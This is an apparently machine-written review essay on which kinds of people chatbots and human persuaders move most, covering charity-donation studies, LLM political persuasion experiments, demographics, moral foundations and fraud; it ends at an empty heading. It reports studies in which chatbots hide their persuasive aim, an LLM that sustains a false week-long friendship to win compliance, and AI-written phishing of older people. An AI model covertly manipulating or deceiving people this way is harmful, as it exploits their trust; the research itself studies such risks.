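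Persuaders also chose their strategies during the conversation, so they could adapt to the persuadee's replies. Wang and colleagues argue that assigning roles at random removed any link between a persuader's strategies and the persuadee's traits, but it did so only until the persuadee began to reply. For example, agreeable people might give so readily that persuaders stop asking them questions and continue only with those who resist. Questions would then be associated with less giving among agreeable people, even if being asked never discouraged anyone from giving.

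The researchers warn readers not to overinterpret the interactions until they have labelled the remaining conversations, but they don't entirely follow this advice. Their conclusion suggests asking people who are more open whether they know the charity, even though that interaction was large (β = 1.40) but not significant. Non-significant interactions may still reflect real patterns, however. The researchers cite an earlier experiment, which used single texts instead of conversations, where emotional arguments worked better on conscientious, open and agreeable people. In their own data, the coefficients for those three traits were also positive (0.36, 0.71 and 0.34), though none was significant.

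Some of the same researchers designed the 2020 chatbot to make its appeals to everyone in the same order. They said this was because the 2019 study had found no significant interaction between appeals and personal traits. The 2019 paper describes its results differently, but this is a reasonable view of how strong its evidence was.

### Promises and payments

In the 300 labelled conversations, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but when they privately entered an amount, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. The researchers reported these groups as 43% and 11%, which fits a total of about 205 people better than 236. More agreeable people seemed more likely to keep their word, but the result was not statistically significant.

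The number of people counted as persuaded therefore depends heavily on which record a researcher uses. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reuses the same 300 conversations and counts 220 donations with a mean of $39.74. Nobody could give more than their pay for the task, so $39.74 can't be the average amount people actually donated.

### A scripted chatbot makes the request

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, replaced the human persuader with a chatbot called Jessie. They paid 790 people on Mechanical Turk $2 each and told them any donation would come out of that payment. Participants answered the same trait questions as in the 2019 study.

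Jessie produced each reply in three steps. First, a classifier sorted the participant's message into one of 14 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. Second, a set of rules picked the type of reply. The program worked through a fixed list: the charity's credentials, emotional and logical appeals, a statement that Jessie would donate too, a request for a small sum and a personal story. If the participant agreed to give, the program asked how much and then whether they would consider giving more. Third, the program worded the reply. It used fixed templates for questions, and it took its appeals from sentences that human persuaders had written in 2019, choosing ones whose original context resembled what the participant had just typed.

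Jessie's classifier read 62% of messages correctly, and hand-written rules raised that to 84%. Some participants complained that Jessie would not accept their answer and kept asking.

Each participant in the experiment was randomly assigned one of two labels and one of four openings, a 2×4 design that gave eight groups of about 100 people each. The label in front of every message was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Before its appeals, the chatbot asked personal questions (such as whether the participant had children), non-personal questions (such as whether they had heard of Save the Children), both or neither.

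Overall, 45% of participants donated. Shi and colleagues compare this with the 54% who donated when the persuaders were human, but the gap is weak evidence about chatbots because the two studies recruited different people at different times and may have involved different sums. The type of question made no significant difference to giving on average.

### Who people thought they were talking to

The label barely affected whether people thought Jessie was human. After the conversation, 36.1% of those who had seen "Jessie (bot)" in front of every message said they had been talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who had seen only "Jessie". Jessie used sentences borrowed from real people, which may have contributed to people thinking it was human. In one conversation, for example, it said it didn't know what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria.

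People who thought Jessie was human did have higher odds of donating, by a factor of about 1.5 (β = 0.44), and the difference was larger when Jessie had asked personal questions. Those who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. Shi and colleagues interpret this as discomfort with a machine that seems to pose as a person.

Participants formed this belief during the conversation, as in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, so this doesn't show that believing Jessie was human made people generous. If Jessie misread a participant's answer and repeated its question, the participant may have concluded that it was a bot and also lost interest in giving.

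The researchers then looked only at people whose belief about their chat partner matched the label. In this group, people who saw "Jessie (bot)" and thought they had talked to a bot had lower odds of giving than people who saw "Jessie" and thought they had talked to a human (β = −0.52, an odds ratio of about 0.6). Comparing the labels here is the same as comparing the beliefs, which were not randomly assigned, so the label may not have caused the difference. The trait analysis used this same reduced group.

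### The traits of people who gave to the chatbot

Shi and colleagues write that they wanted to know what kind of people are more easily persuaded so that others could prepare countermeasures against unethical persuasion. Three traits predicted giving:

| Trait | β | Odds ratio | If 45% of people without the trait give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium income | 0.81 | 2.2 | 65% with it give |
| Being male | 0.62 | 1.9 | 60% with it give |
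| Care | 0.42 | 1.5 | 55% with one point more give |

An odds ratio of 2.25 means that the odds of giving were 2.25 times as high for people on medium incomes as for the comparison group, not that they were 2.25 times as likely to give. If 45% of the comparison group give, their odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 1.84, which is a probability of about 65% (1.84/2.84), less than one and a half times 45%.

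The traits also can't be ranked by their odds ratios, because being male is a category, while care is a score whose odds ratio applies to each unit. A two-unit difference in care would multiply the odds by 1.5 twice, or by about 2.3, the same as the odds ratio for medium income.

The analysis covers roughly half the participants. If the labels divided the 790 people evenly, about 252 people saw "Jessie (bot)" and believed it, and about 135 saw "Jessie" and thought they were talking to a human. That comes to about 390 people, or 49%. Losing half the sample makes the estimates less precise, but the way in which people left it is a bigger problem, because it can create differences between groups that did not exist. Here is an invented example with 100 men and 100 women who all saw the plain "Jessie" label:

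| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Gave | 45 | 45 |
| Gave and thought Jessie was human | 30 | 20 |
| Didn't give but thought Jessie was human | 10 | 20 |
| Share giving among those who thought Jessie was human | 75% | 50% |

In this example, men and women are equally generous. But most of the men who don't give decide that Jessie is a bot, while the women who don't give are more willing to think of it as a person. Once the researcher drops everyone who thought Jessie was a bot, the remaining men have three times the odds of giving that the remaining women have. Nobody knows whether this happened in the real data. Repeating the trait analysis on all 790 people would avoid the problem.

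Shi and colleagues also looked at whether people gave the amount they had named in the conversation. People with a more rational decision style and people who cared more about purity were more likely to do so. People who thought they were talking to a human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount, perhaps because they felt pressure to appear generous in front of a person. Because the measure only checks whether the two amounts match, someone who refused to donate and gave nothing would count as consistent, unless the researchers left out people who refused, which they don't mention doing. The traits linked to consistency might therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse.

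### Comparing the two lists

Of the traits that either study reported as predicting a donation, only caring appears in both:

| Trait | Human persuader (2019) | Chatbot (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | More giving | More giving |
| Agreeableness, age, benevolence | More giving | Not reported as predictors |
| Rational decision style | More giving | Not reported for giving, but predicted matching the named amount |
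| Being male | No detectable difference | More giving |
| Income | No detectable difference | More giving at medium income |

Caring is also the most convincing of the three results from 2020, because the 2019 study had already identified it and the odds ratio was about 1.5 both times. On its own, the 2020 *p*-value of below 0.05 would be weak evidence for one trait picked out of more than 23.

Agreeableness may still matter, because with some 390 people a real relationship could easily miss significance.

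The two income results can both be right. Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line in 2019, while Shi and colleagues used income categories in 2020. If people with middle incomes give the most and those at both ends give less, a straight line can come out flat. McGuire's theory of reception and yielding allows for such a peak, but neither study predicted one, and Shi and colleagues don't give the income range they counted as medium.

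The results for men are harder to reconcile, because Jessie's appeals came from the human persuaders of 2019, who had no more success with men than with women. *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022) gives some support for a real difference. Participants in that experiment read a message from another participant before choosing whether to trigger a donation. Men responded strongly to arguments about the good that a donation would do, and women responded less to moral arguments of any kind. But the selection of participants in the chatbot study could also have produced its result for men, and one experiment with short messages can't show which explanation is right.

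### Would caring people have given anyway?

Neither study had a group that met no persuader, so the trait results can't separate baseline predictors from moderators. The figures for caring in 2020 fit all of the following situations, in which half the participants are caring and half are not:

| Caring people, without and with the chatbot | Others, without and with the chatbot | More susceptible |
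|---|---|---|
| 40% → 50% | 30% → 40% | Neither |
| 30% → 50% | 30% → 40% | Caring people |
| 50% → 50% | 20% → 40% | Others |

In every row, 45% of people donate after talking with the chatbot, and the odds ratio for caring is 1.5. The rows differ only in the figures for people who don't talk with the chatbot, which neither study collected.

Charity experiments that do include a control group show how much having one can matter. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, 1,662 people could give to one of two humanitarian organisations. A moral nudge raised the average donation from 5.85 to 8.29 cents for one organisation and from 8.93 to 13.04 cents for the other, so roughly 70% of the money given by nudged participants would have been donated without the nudge.

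The closest evidence on caring people comes from a study without a chatbot or any other persuader. *On the determinants of other-regarding behavior* (Burr, O'Grady and colleagues, 2019) tested whether moral foundations predict real donations. *Moral foundations and decisions to donate bonus to charity* (O'Grady and Vandegrift, 2019) describes the procedure. Workers on Mechanical Turk filled in the moral foundations questionnaire, answered questions about social problems, and then learned that they had earned a $1 bonus. They could keep it or give any part of it to their choice of three charities. Of the 523 people who passed the attention checks, 52% gave something.

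That is about as many as gave to the persuaders in the other two studies, but it doesn't show that persuasion achieved nothing. The researchers doubled every donation, let people choose the charity, and started the slider at the full dollar, so people had to move it to keep any money. These three features probably encouraged giving. Only 36 participants had Save the Children as an option, and 64% of them gave to one of their three charities.

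When the options did not include a veterans' charity, people with higher combined scores on the moral foundations of care and fairness gave more. Nobody had tried to persuade them, so they can't have given more because they were easier to persuade.

When the options did include a veterans' charity, people who put more weight on loyalty tended to give more, and those who put more weight on authority tended to give less. A researcher who had used human persuaders or a chatbot to raise money for veterans might therefore have reported that people who value loyalty are the easiest to persuade. The 2019 and 2020 studies probably measured, in part, how well a person's values matched a children's charity.

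Other studies without a chatbot also link caring to giving. Nilsson, Erlandsson and Västfjäll (2016), in *The congruency between moral foundations and intentions to donate, self-reported donations, and actual donations*, found that concern with care and fairness predicted real donations in experiments with 126 and 200 people. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, invited 1,076 British people to give some of their earnings to a refugee charity. Each additional point on care roughly doubled the odds of giving (an odds ratio of 2.04). Most participants had first read a passage about refugees that appealed to a particular moral foundation, but the choice of appeal did not change their giving.

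The one contrary result comes from *Pure Prosociality?* (2026), a diary study in which Nowakowska found that purity was the only moral foundation related to people's intentions to give coins or time. The study had 74 participants and measured intentions, so it is weaker evidence than the studies of real donations.

The most likely explanation for the result on caring is therefore that caring people give more to children's charities in general. They may also be easier or harder to persuade than other people, but we can't tell which from these studies.

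The persuaders in the 2019 data can partly substitute for a control group, because they answered the same questions about their traits and were assigned their role at random. If caring predicted giving just as well among persuaders as among persuadees, that would suggest the link between caring and giving had little to do with the pitch. Wang and colleagues report trait coefficients only for persuadees, but they have released the data. The test would still be rough, because persuaders had spent the conversation praising the charity and some had promised to give as well, so they may have persuaded themselves.

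A better experiment would randomly assign some people to a control group, who would be offered the chance to give without meeting a persuader. It would also have to be much larger, because detecting a 10-point difference in the chatbot's effect, as in the middle row of the table above, would take nearly 3,000 people. With 790 participants, half of them in the control group, researchers would detect it less than a third of the time.

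## Age, gender, education, income and politics

Three research projects from 2025 and 2026 provide most of the evidence on how demographics and political views relate to AI persuasion. Each used conversational LLMs and had thousands of participants, many more than the donation studies. The researchers collected standard demographic data but rarely tested whether the chatbot persuaded some demographic groups more than others.

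### The three projects

In a June 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. Their website paired each of 6,923 people at random with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. They didn't tell people whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

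The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Effect compared with control (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
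| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. This cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

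In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment used the same charity as in 2019 and 2020 but added a control group. Talking to the AI raised the share of the bonus people gave by 21.3 percentage points (16.6 to 26.0), and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6). When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

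Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the people in their first two experiments by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 groups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only people's attitude before the conversation and their knowledge of the issue changed the size of the AI's advantage.

The researchers tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders differed between groups, so this result does not show that AI persuades all kinds of people about equally. Suppose a chatbot moves young people by 18 points and old people by 8, while human persuaders move them by 12 and 2. The chatbot leads by 6 points in both groups, so its lead does not vary with age, even though the young are much easier to persuade.

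The petition experiments, by some of the same researchers, did compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group, about a fifth of the sample. The chatbots argued for causes such as nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and proportional representation, and were instructed to hide that they were trying to persuade people. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

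The researchers included age, gender, education and income in the regression only as covariates, to check that the average effect held up, which it did. They didn't report interactions between these characteristics and the chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether any of the four moderates the chatbot's effect.

In the third project, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans, Canadians and Poles talked with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. After the conversation, the ratings of people who had talked with opposing AIs differed by 2.9 points in the United States (2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). These figures combine the effects of both AIs, so a gap of 10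 points might mean that each moved people by 5. Unlike the people in the petition experiments, these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press summary, 2025).

Lin and colleagues used a causal forest to look for moderators in Canada and Poland. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits participants by trait where the effect differs most between the two resulting groups, then averages the results of many such searches. It doesn't assume that the effect changes linearly with a trait. The researchers gave it 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including age, gender, education and income, and estimated the effects on data they had held back. They chose this analysis after the experiments, so its results are hypotheses for later studies to test.

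### Age

Before chatbots, the best-known evidence on age came from surveys that interviewed the same American voters several times. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) found that people aged 18 to 25 changed their political attitudes most between interviews, and that attitudes became more stable after that age and stayed so. But *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) found that both the youngest and the oldest adults were more open to change than the middle-aged.

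People with stable attitudes aren't necessarily hard to persuade. A woman of 60 who has kept the same job, friends and newspaper for twenty years may rarely hear a new argument, so her attitudes will look stable in a survey even if a good argument would change her mind. An experiment avoids this problem by giving people of every age the same chance to hear the argument.

In Poland, Lin and colleagues' causal forest ranked age as the most important trait, and the AI had less effect on older people. The estimate varied age while holding the other traits, including trust in AI and everyday use of it, at their median. Older people's unfamiliarity with chatbots is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

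The Polish result is the clearest on age from the three projects, and it contradicts the common assumption that older people are the easiest to sway, but it is fragile. The ranking depends on how often the forest split people by each trait. This favours traits with many values, because a forest can split age in dozens of places but gender in only one or two. In Canada the same method ranked trust in AI first, not age. If the Polish result is real, it may be specific to elections. Older voters have often supported the same party for decades, and they might be less resistant to an argument about a new topic.

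### Gender

Alice Eagly and Linda Carli (1981) pooled decades of experiments in *Sex of Researchers and Sex-Typed Communications as Determinants of Sex Differences in Influenceability*. Women were slightly easier to persuade than men, by about 0.16 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen woman moves further than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time. The difference was larger, around 0.3, when people faced pressure from a group. Male researchers found larger differences than female researchers, so part of the gap may have come from how researchers chose topics or reported results.

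If chatbots produced the same difference, most experiments would be too small to detect it. By Gelman's formula, detecting an interaction of 0.16 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 4,900 people if half are in a control group, and about 7,700 if only a fifth are. The two petition studies, with 8,000 and 9,950 responses, were large enough to look for a difference of this size in attitudes, but the researchers used gender only as a covariate.

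In the election experiments, the causal forests ranked gender below trust in AI in Canada and below age in Poland. None of the three projects reports that chatbots persuade one gender more easily than the other, so the higher odds of giving among men in the 2020 chatbot study remain an isolated result.

### Education and intelligence

In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's theory against earlier experiments. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, a pattern the theory allows. But the more intelligent people were, the harder they were to influence. The theory can fit this too, if most of the messages were simple enough for nearly everyone to follow.

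Chatbot messages may not be so simple. In the expert comparison, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters averaged 54. A reader who struggles with long text might miss much of what the AI wrote and so be harder to persuade, or might take the number of claims as a sign that the AI knew the subject. The version of the AI that wrote short replies could help distinguish these possibilities. If length is an obstacle for less educated people, shorter replies should reduce the AI's persuasive effect on them less than on others, and might even increase it.

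The closest evidence is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This may be because knowledgeable people can argue back against a stream of facts, or because human persuaders do better with an informed partner while the AI does equally well with everyone.

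Education is a poor measure of either intelligence or knowledge. An engineer with a doctorate may know less about asylum policy than a care worker who left school at 16 but has followed the issue for years. None of the three projects reports how persuasive AI was at different levels of education, so there is no direct counterpart for chatbots to the older finding on intelligence.

### Income, financial strain and stakes

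Income could matter to persuasion for three reasons, which a single survey question about household income mixes together. The first is income itself, which goes along with education, occupation and where people live. The second is financial strain, or difficulty paying for what one needs. A retired couple with a small pension and no mortgage may feel little strain, while a well-paid lawyer with large debts may feel a great deal. The third is the stake, or how much the money in question matters to the person deciding. The lawyer won't notice giving away a £1 bonus, but it may matter to someone who fills in surveys to pay for groceries.

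Financial strain can make people harder or easier to persuade, depending on the request. Someone under financial strain has a good reason to refuse a charity, whoever asks, but may find an offer of easy money more tempting than others do. Studies of donations and studies of investment offers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how easily such people are persuaded.

The 2020 chatbot study found that people with medium incomes were the most likely to donate, but it had no control group. None of the three later projects supports that result. The petition researchers used income only as a covariate. Lin and colleagues' causal forests could have detected a peak at medium incomes, but they ranked other traits higher, and the outcome was a preference between politicians. The 2026 donation experiment would be the best test because it used the same charity and had a control group, but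 its main analysis adjusts for age and ideology and does not include income.

Even that experiment might not have given a clear answer, because its control group had only 341 people. If a third of participants had medium incomes, the AI's effect on them would have to differ from its effect on everyone else by more than a third of a standard deviation for the researchers to detect the difference reliably.

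In the first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave people a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, from which they could donate. Talking to the chatbot raised donations by £0.08 on average, and by £0.12 among people with the two larger bonuses. If the four bonuses were equally common, the increase for the two smaller ones was around £0.04, so the chatbot shifted roughly 4% to 5% of the available money in both groups. This gives little sign that people become harder to persuade as the sum grows, but £4 is still a small sum. The researchers also varied only the amount, and £4 means more to some people than to others. Asking participants about financial strain before randomising the bonus would let researchers separate the effect of the amount from the effect of how much it matters to the person.

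### Political views and persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. For example, if supporters of a policy rate it at 70 and opponents at 30, an argument for it might move them to 75 and 35, leaving them still 40 points apart. On Coppock's account, lasting disagreement doesn't show that people ignore arguments they dislike. He also found hardly any cases of backfire in his experiments, where an argument pushes its opponents further away.

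If he is right, people's political views before a conversation should strongly predict what they think after it, but only weakly predict how much their opinions change.

The AI experiments support Coppock on the direction of persuasion. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues had the AI argue against people's views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic substances. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation (6.0 to 23.7) and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it (2.3 to 8.9). The AI's persuasiveness also doesn't seem to depend on which side it takes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven LLMs on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements across issues and for stances on both sides.

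The sizes of these shifts are less similar. In Massachusetts, opponents moved 9.3 points further than supporters, but the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 19, and the two groups heard opposite arguments. A better test gives everyone the same argument. In the large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect on people who initially disagreed was about 60% larger than the average effect. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale and have probably heard the arguments before. Coppock mostly studied written messages with small effects, so the groups could not differ much.

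In the national election experiments, Lin and colleagues report that preferences shifted mostly among people who opposed the AI's candidate. Yet in all three countries, the gap in preferences between people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates was similar in size whichever candidate they had preferred at first. Both results can be true. Suppose each chatbot moves its opponents by 3 points and has no effect on its own side. Trump supporters then move 3 points with the pro-Harris chatbot and not at all with the pro-Trump one, while Harris supporters do the reverse, so the gap is 3 points in both camps.

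The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 points, with almost the same effect among Harris and Trump supporters (a difference of −0.2, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.7). The researchers found no clear difference between the two sides' supporters for Trump or for either Canadian candidate. They suggest that the effects may be similar because opponents change their preference while supporters become more likely to vote.

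The split by prior support in the petition experiments, where supporters signed and the others changed their attitudes, fits this explanation. The results on voting are patchier. Here is how much more likely supporters of each candidate said they were to vote after talking to the chatbot on their own side, compared with supporters who talked to the opposing one:

| Supporters of | Difference in likelihood of voting, 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
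|---|---|
| Trump | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Harris | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.2) |
| Carney | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.7) |
| Poilievre | 1.6 (−0.9 to 4.0) |
| Trzaskowski | 4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 (−6.1 to 2.0) |

Many participants had already rated their likelihood of voting at 100, so their rating could not rise. Among Americans who had given a lower rating, the effect was 4.0 points for Trump supporters (1.2 to 6.9) and 5.2 points for Harris supporters (2.3 to 8.0).

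Of the characteristics in this section, prior opinion has the strongest evidence of affecting how much AI persuades people. A campaign trying to change minds would have the most effect on its opponents, while one seeking signatures or turnout would have the most effect on supporters who hadn't yet acted.

### Fraud

Surveys of fraud victims can't answer the question of who is susceptible, because how much a group loses depends on more than how easily its members are persuaded:

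average loss = chance of contact × chance of paying once contacted × amount paid

Suppose fraudsters contact 10% of young people and 20% of old people, and 5% of those contacted in each group pay. If each young victim loses £500 and each old victim loses £2,000, the average loss is £2.50 per young person and £20 per old person, eight times as much, even though old people are no easier to deceive.

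Fraudsters also choose their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into the work. These operations build a friendship or romance by text message over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In the first few conversations, workers collect the target's age, job, family background and investment experience. They look for money, loneliness and eagerness to connect, and drop people who have limited means, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Victims of these scams will therefore tend to be better off than average, even if poorer people are just as easy to deceive.

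The same researchers simulated the trust-building part of such a scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, both of whom they believed were human. One was an LLM that made typing errors, paused before replying and followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. The other was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the LLM's request and about four (18%) with the human's. Volunteers also trusted the LLM more (*p* = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

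This comparison has several weaknesses. The LLM recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the first app. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners lacked real scammers' experience and pressure to succeed. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. The experiment shows that an LLM can keep up a false friendship for a week and win some compliance. But it included only 14 women and 8 men, most of them university graduates, which is far too few to show which kinds of people are most at risk.

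In fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties are more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money, but the typical loss is larger for the older group. These figures cover only people who report a fraud, and those who lose small sums may not report it.

Most experiments on AI scams and older people have not included younger people for comparison. Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) describes training in which GPT-4o plays a scammer on WeChat so that older adults can practise spotting the signs. Both projects start from the reasonable concern that older people have more to lose. To find out whether they are also easier to deceive, researchers would have to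 send the same messages to younger people and compare the rates.

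## Moral foundations and messages tailored to the person

Two people of the same age and income can disagree completely about what makes a policy right. People with certain moral outlooks might be easier to persuade whatever the argument. Alternatively, moral outlook might make no difference to how easily people are persuaded in general, but each person might respond best to arguments about things they already value.

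Suppose any argument moves people who value loyalty by 12 points and everyone else by 6. A fraudster would then look for people who value loyalty. Now suppose those people move 12 points for an argument about loyalty and 6 for one about care, while everyone else does the reverse. Neither group is then easier to persuade overall, so the fraudster has to work out which argument to use on each person. The link between caring and donating can't show which case is closer to the truth, because caring people may give more even when nobody asks them to.

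### Chatbots that change moral judgements

Two research teams showed in 2026 that chatbots can change people's moral judgements, but neither tested whether people's moral foundations affect how much their judgements change.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

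In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone. Harming someone would bring about a greater good in only half the dilemmas. By comparing answers to the two halves, the researchers separately scored how strongly each person rejected harm (the deontological score) and favoured the greater good (the utilitarian score). The deontological chatbot raised the average deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60, about one standard deviation, and the score was still 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot raised the average utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was 0.44 two weeks later.

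The second study had 274 participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas on its own, and found similar shifts. Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The researchers estimate that the deontological chatbot, by making people more deontological, lowered agreement with 10 of the 11, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and firearm restrictions. This estimate assumes that people's moral scores affected their views on policy, which random assignment to a chatbot can't show.

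Lyu and colleagues think the effects probably vary with personality, thinking style and ideology, but they didn't examine this. Their data could be used to test whether people who initially leaned towards deontology were harder to persuade towards utilitarianism. With 124 people, that test would only detect a large difference.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. It argued against their rating for four of the acts and made small talk for the other four. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2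 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that figure.

The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, so some of the shift could have happened without the chatbot. The small-talk acts are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation with further analyses.

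Participants also answered questions about their personality and attitudes to AI. The paper lists no moral foundations questionnaire, although the acts came from a set designed around those foundations. The study was too small to show much about which types of people are susceptible, and its two questions on agreeableness didn't correlate positively with each other.

### The same policy in different moral terms

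Moral reframing means arguing for the same policy in terms of different moral foundations, depending on the audience. Suppose a council wants to pay for insulating old houses. A campaigner might tell someone who scores high on care that elderly people fall ill every winter in homes they can't keep warm. She might tell someone who scores high on loyalty that these people built the town, and that a town looks after its own. Both arguments may be true, and the policy and its cost are the same in each.

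Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested how much people with different moral outlooks respond to such arguments. They asked Americans how much they agreed with nine positions, such as that pornography should be illegal or that healthcare should be universal, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later, the same people rated the positions again. One group first read a short argument for each position based on care or fairness. A second group read arguments based on loyalty, authority or purity, which the researchers call "binding" foundations because they concern holding a group together. A control group read no arguments. These are the average changes among the liberals and conservatives in the final sample of 375 people, which also included moderates:

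| | No argument | Care or fairness argument | Binding argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Compared with reading nothing, after which agreement fell slightly, reading arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points. Arguments based on the binding foundations moved conservatives by 8 points and had no detectable effect on liberals. This fits what the two groups said they valued. Liberals averaged 3.7 out of 5 on care and fairness and 1.8 on the binding foundations, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9.

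Moral scores predicted how far people moved towards the position, even among those with similar politics. Among people who read arguments about care and fairness, each extra point on those foundations was associated with 10.7 points more movement. Among those who read binding arguments, it was associated with 7.8 points less. In the control group, the scores barely predicted movement. People who scored high on care and fairness were therefore not easier or harder to persuade in general.

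These results come from short texts, not chatbots, and from about 120 people in each group. Participants also filled in the moral questionnaire after reading the arguments, although average scores did not differ detectably between groups.

Another result shows how careless answers could make some people look generally persuadable. When Jansson and Strimling included participants who had failed attention checks, people with high binding scores also seemed to respond more to arguments about care and fairness. This pattern came from participants who had said that being good at maths was relevant to whether an action was moral. The researchers suggest that these participants may have ticked high numbers throughout.

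Liberals and conservatives responded differently, but knowing people's politics would hardly have helped a persuader in this experiment. The persuader could have sent everyone care and fairness arguments, which worked much better than binding ones on liberals and at least as well on conservatives. Knowing people's moral scores might have helped more. The researchers' regressions imply that a moderate who scores 2 on the binding foundations would respond better to binding arguments than to care and fairness ones if she scored below about 3.1 on care and fairness, but the estimates behind that cut-off are very imprecise.

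Earlier results on moral reframing are mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes two experiments on the 2016 US presidential election. As Jansson and Strimling summarise them, an argument that Trump was disloyal reduced conservatives' support for him more than an argument that he was unfair. But in the second experiment, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' responses was not significant for two of the three outcomes and was marginally significant for the third. In the British refugee experiment, Mobayed and Sanders found that people's moral foundations robustly predicted their attitudes to refugees. Reframing a passage to appeal to those foundations changed attitudes less reliably, and not always in the expected direction.

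### Messages written for one kind of person

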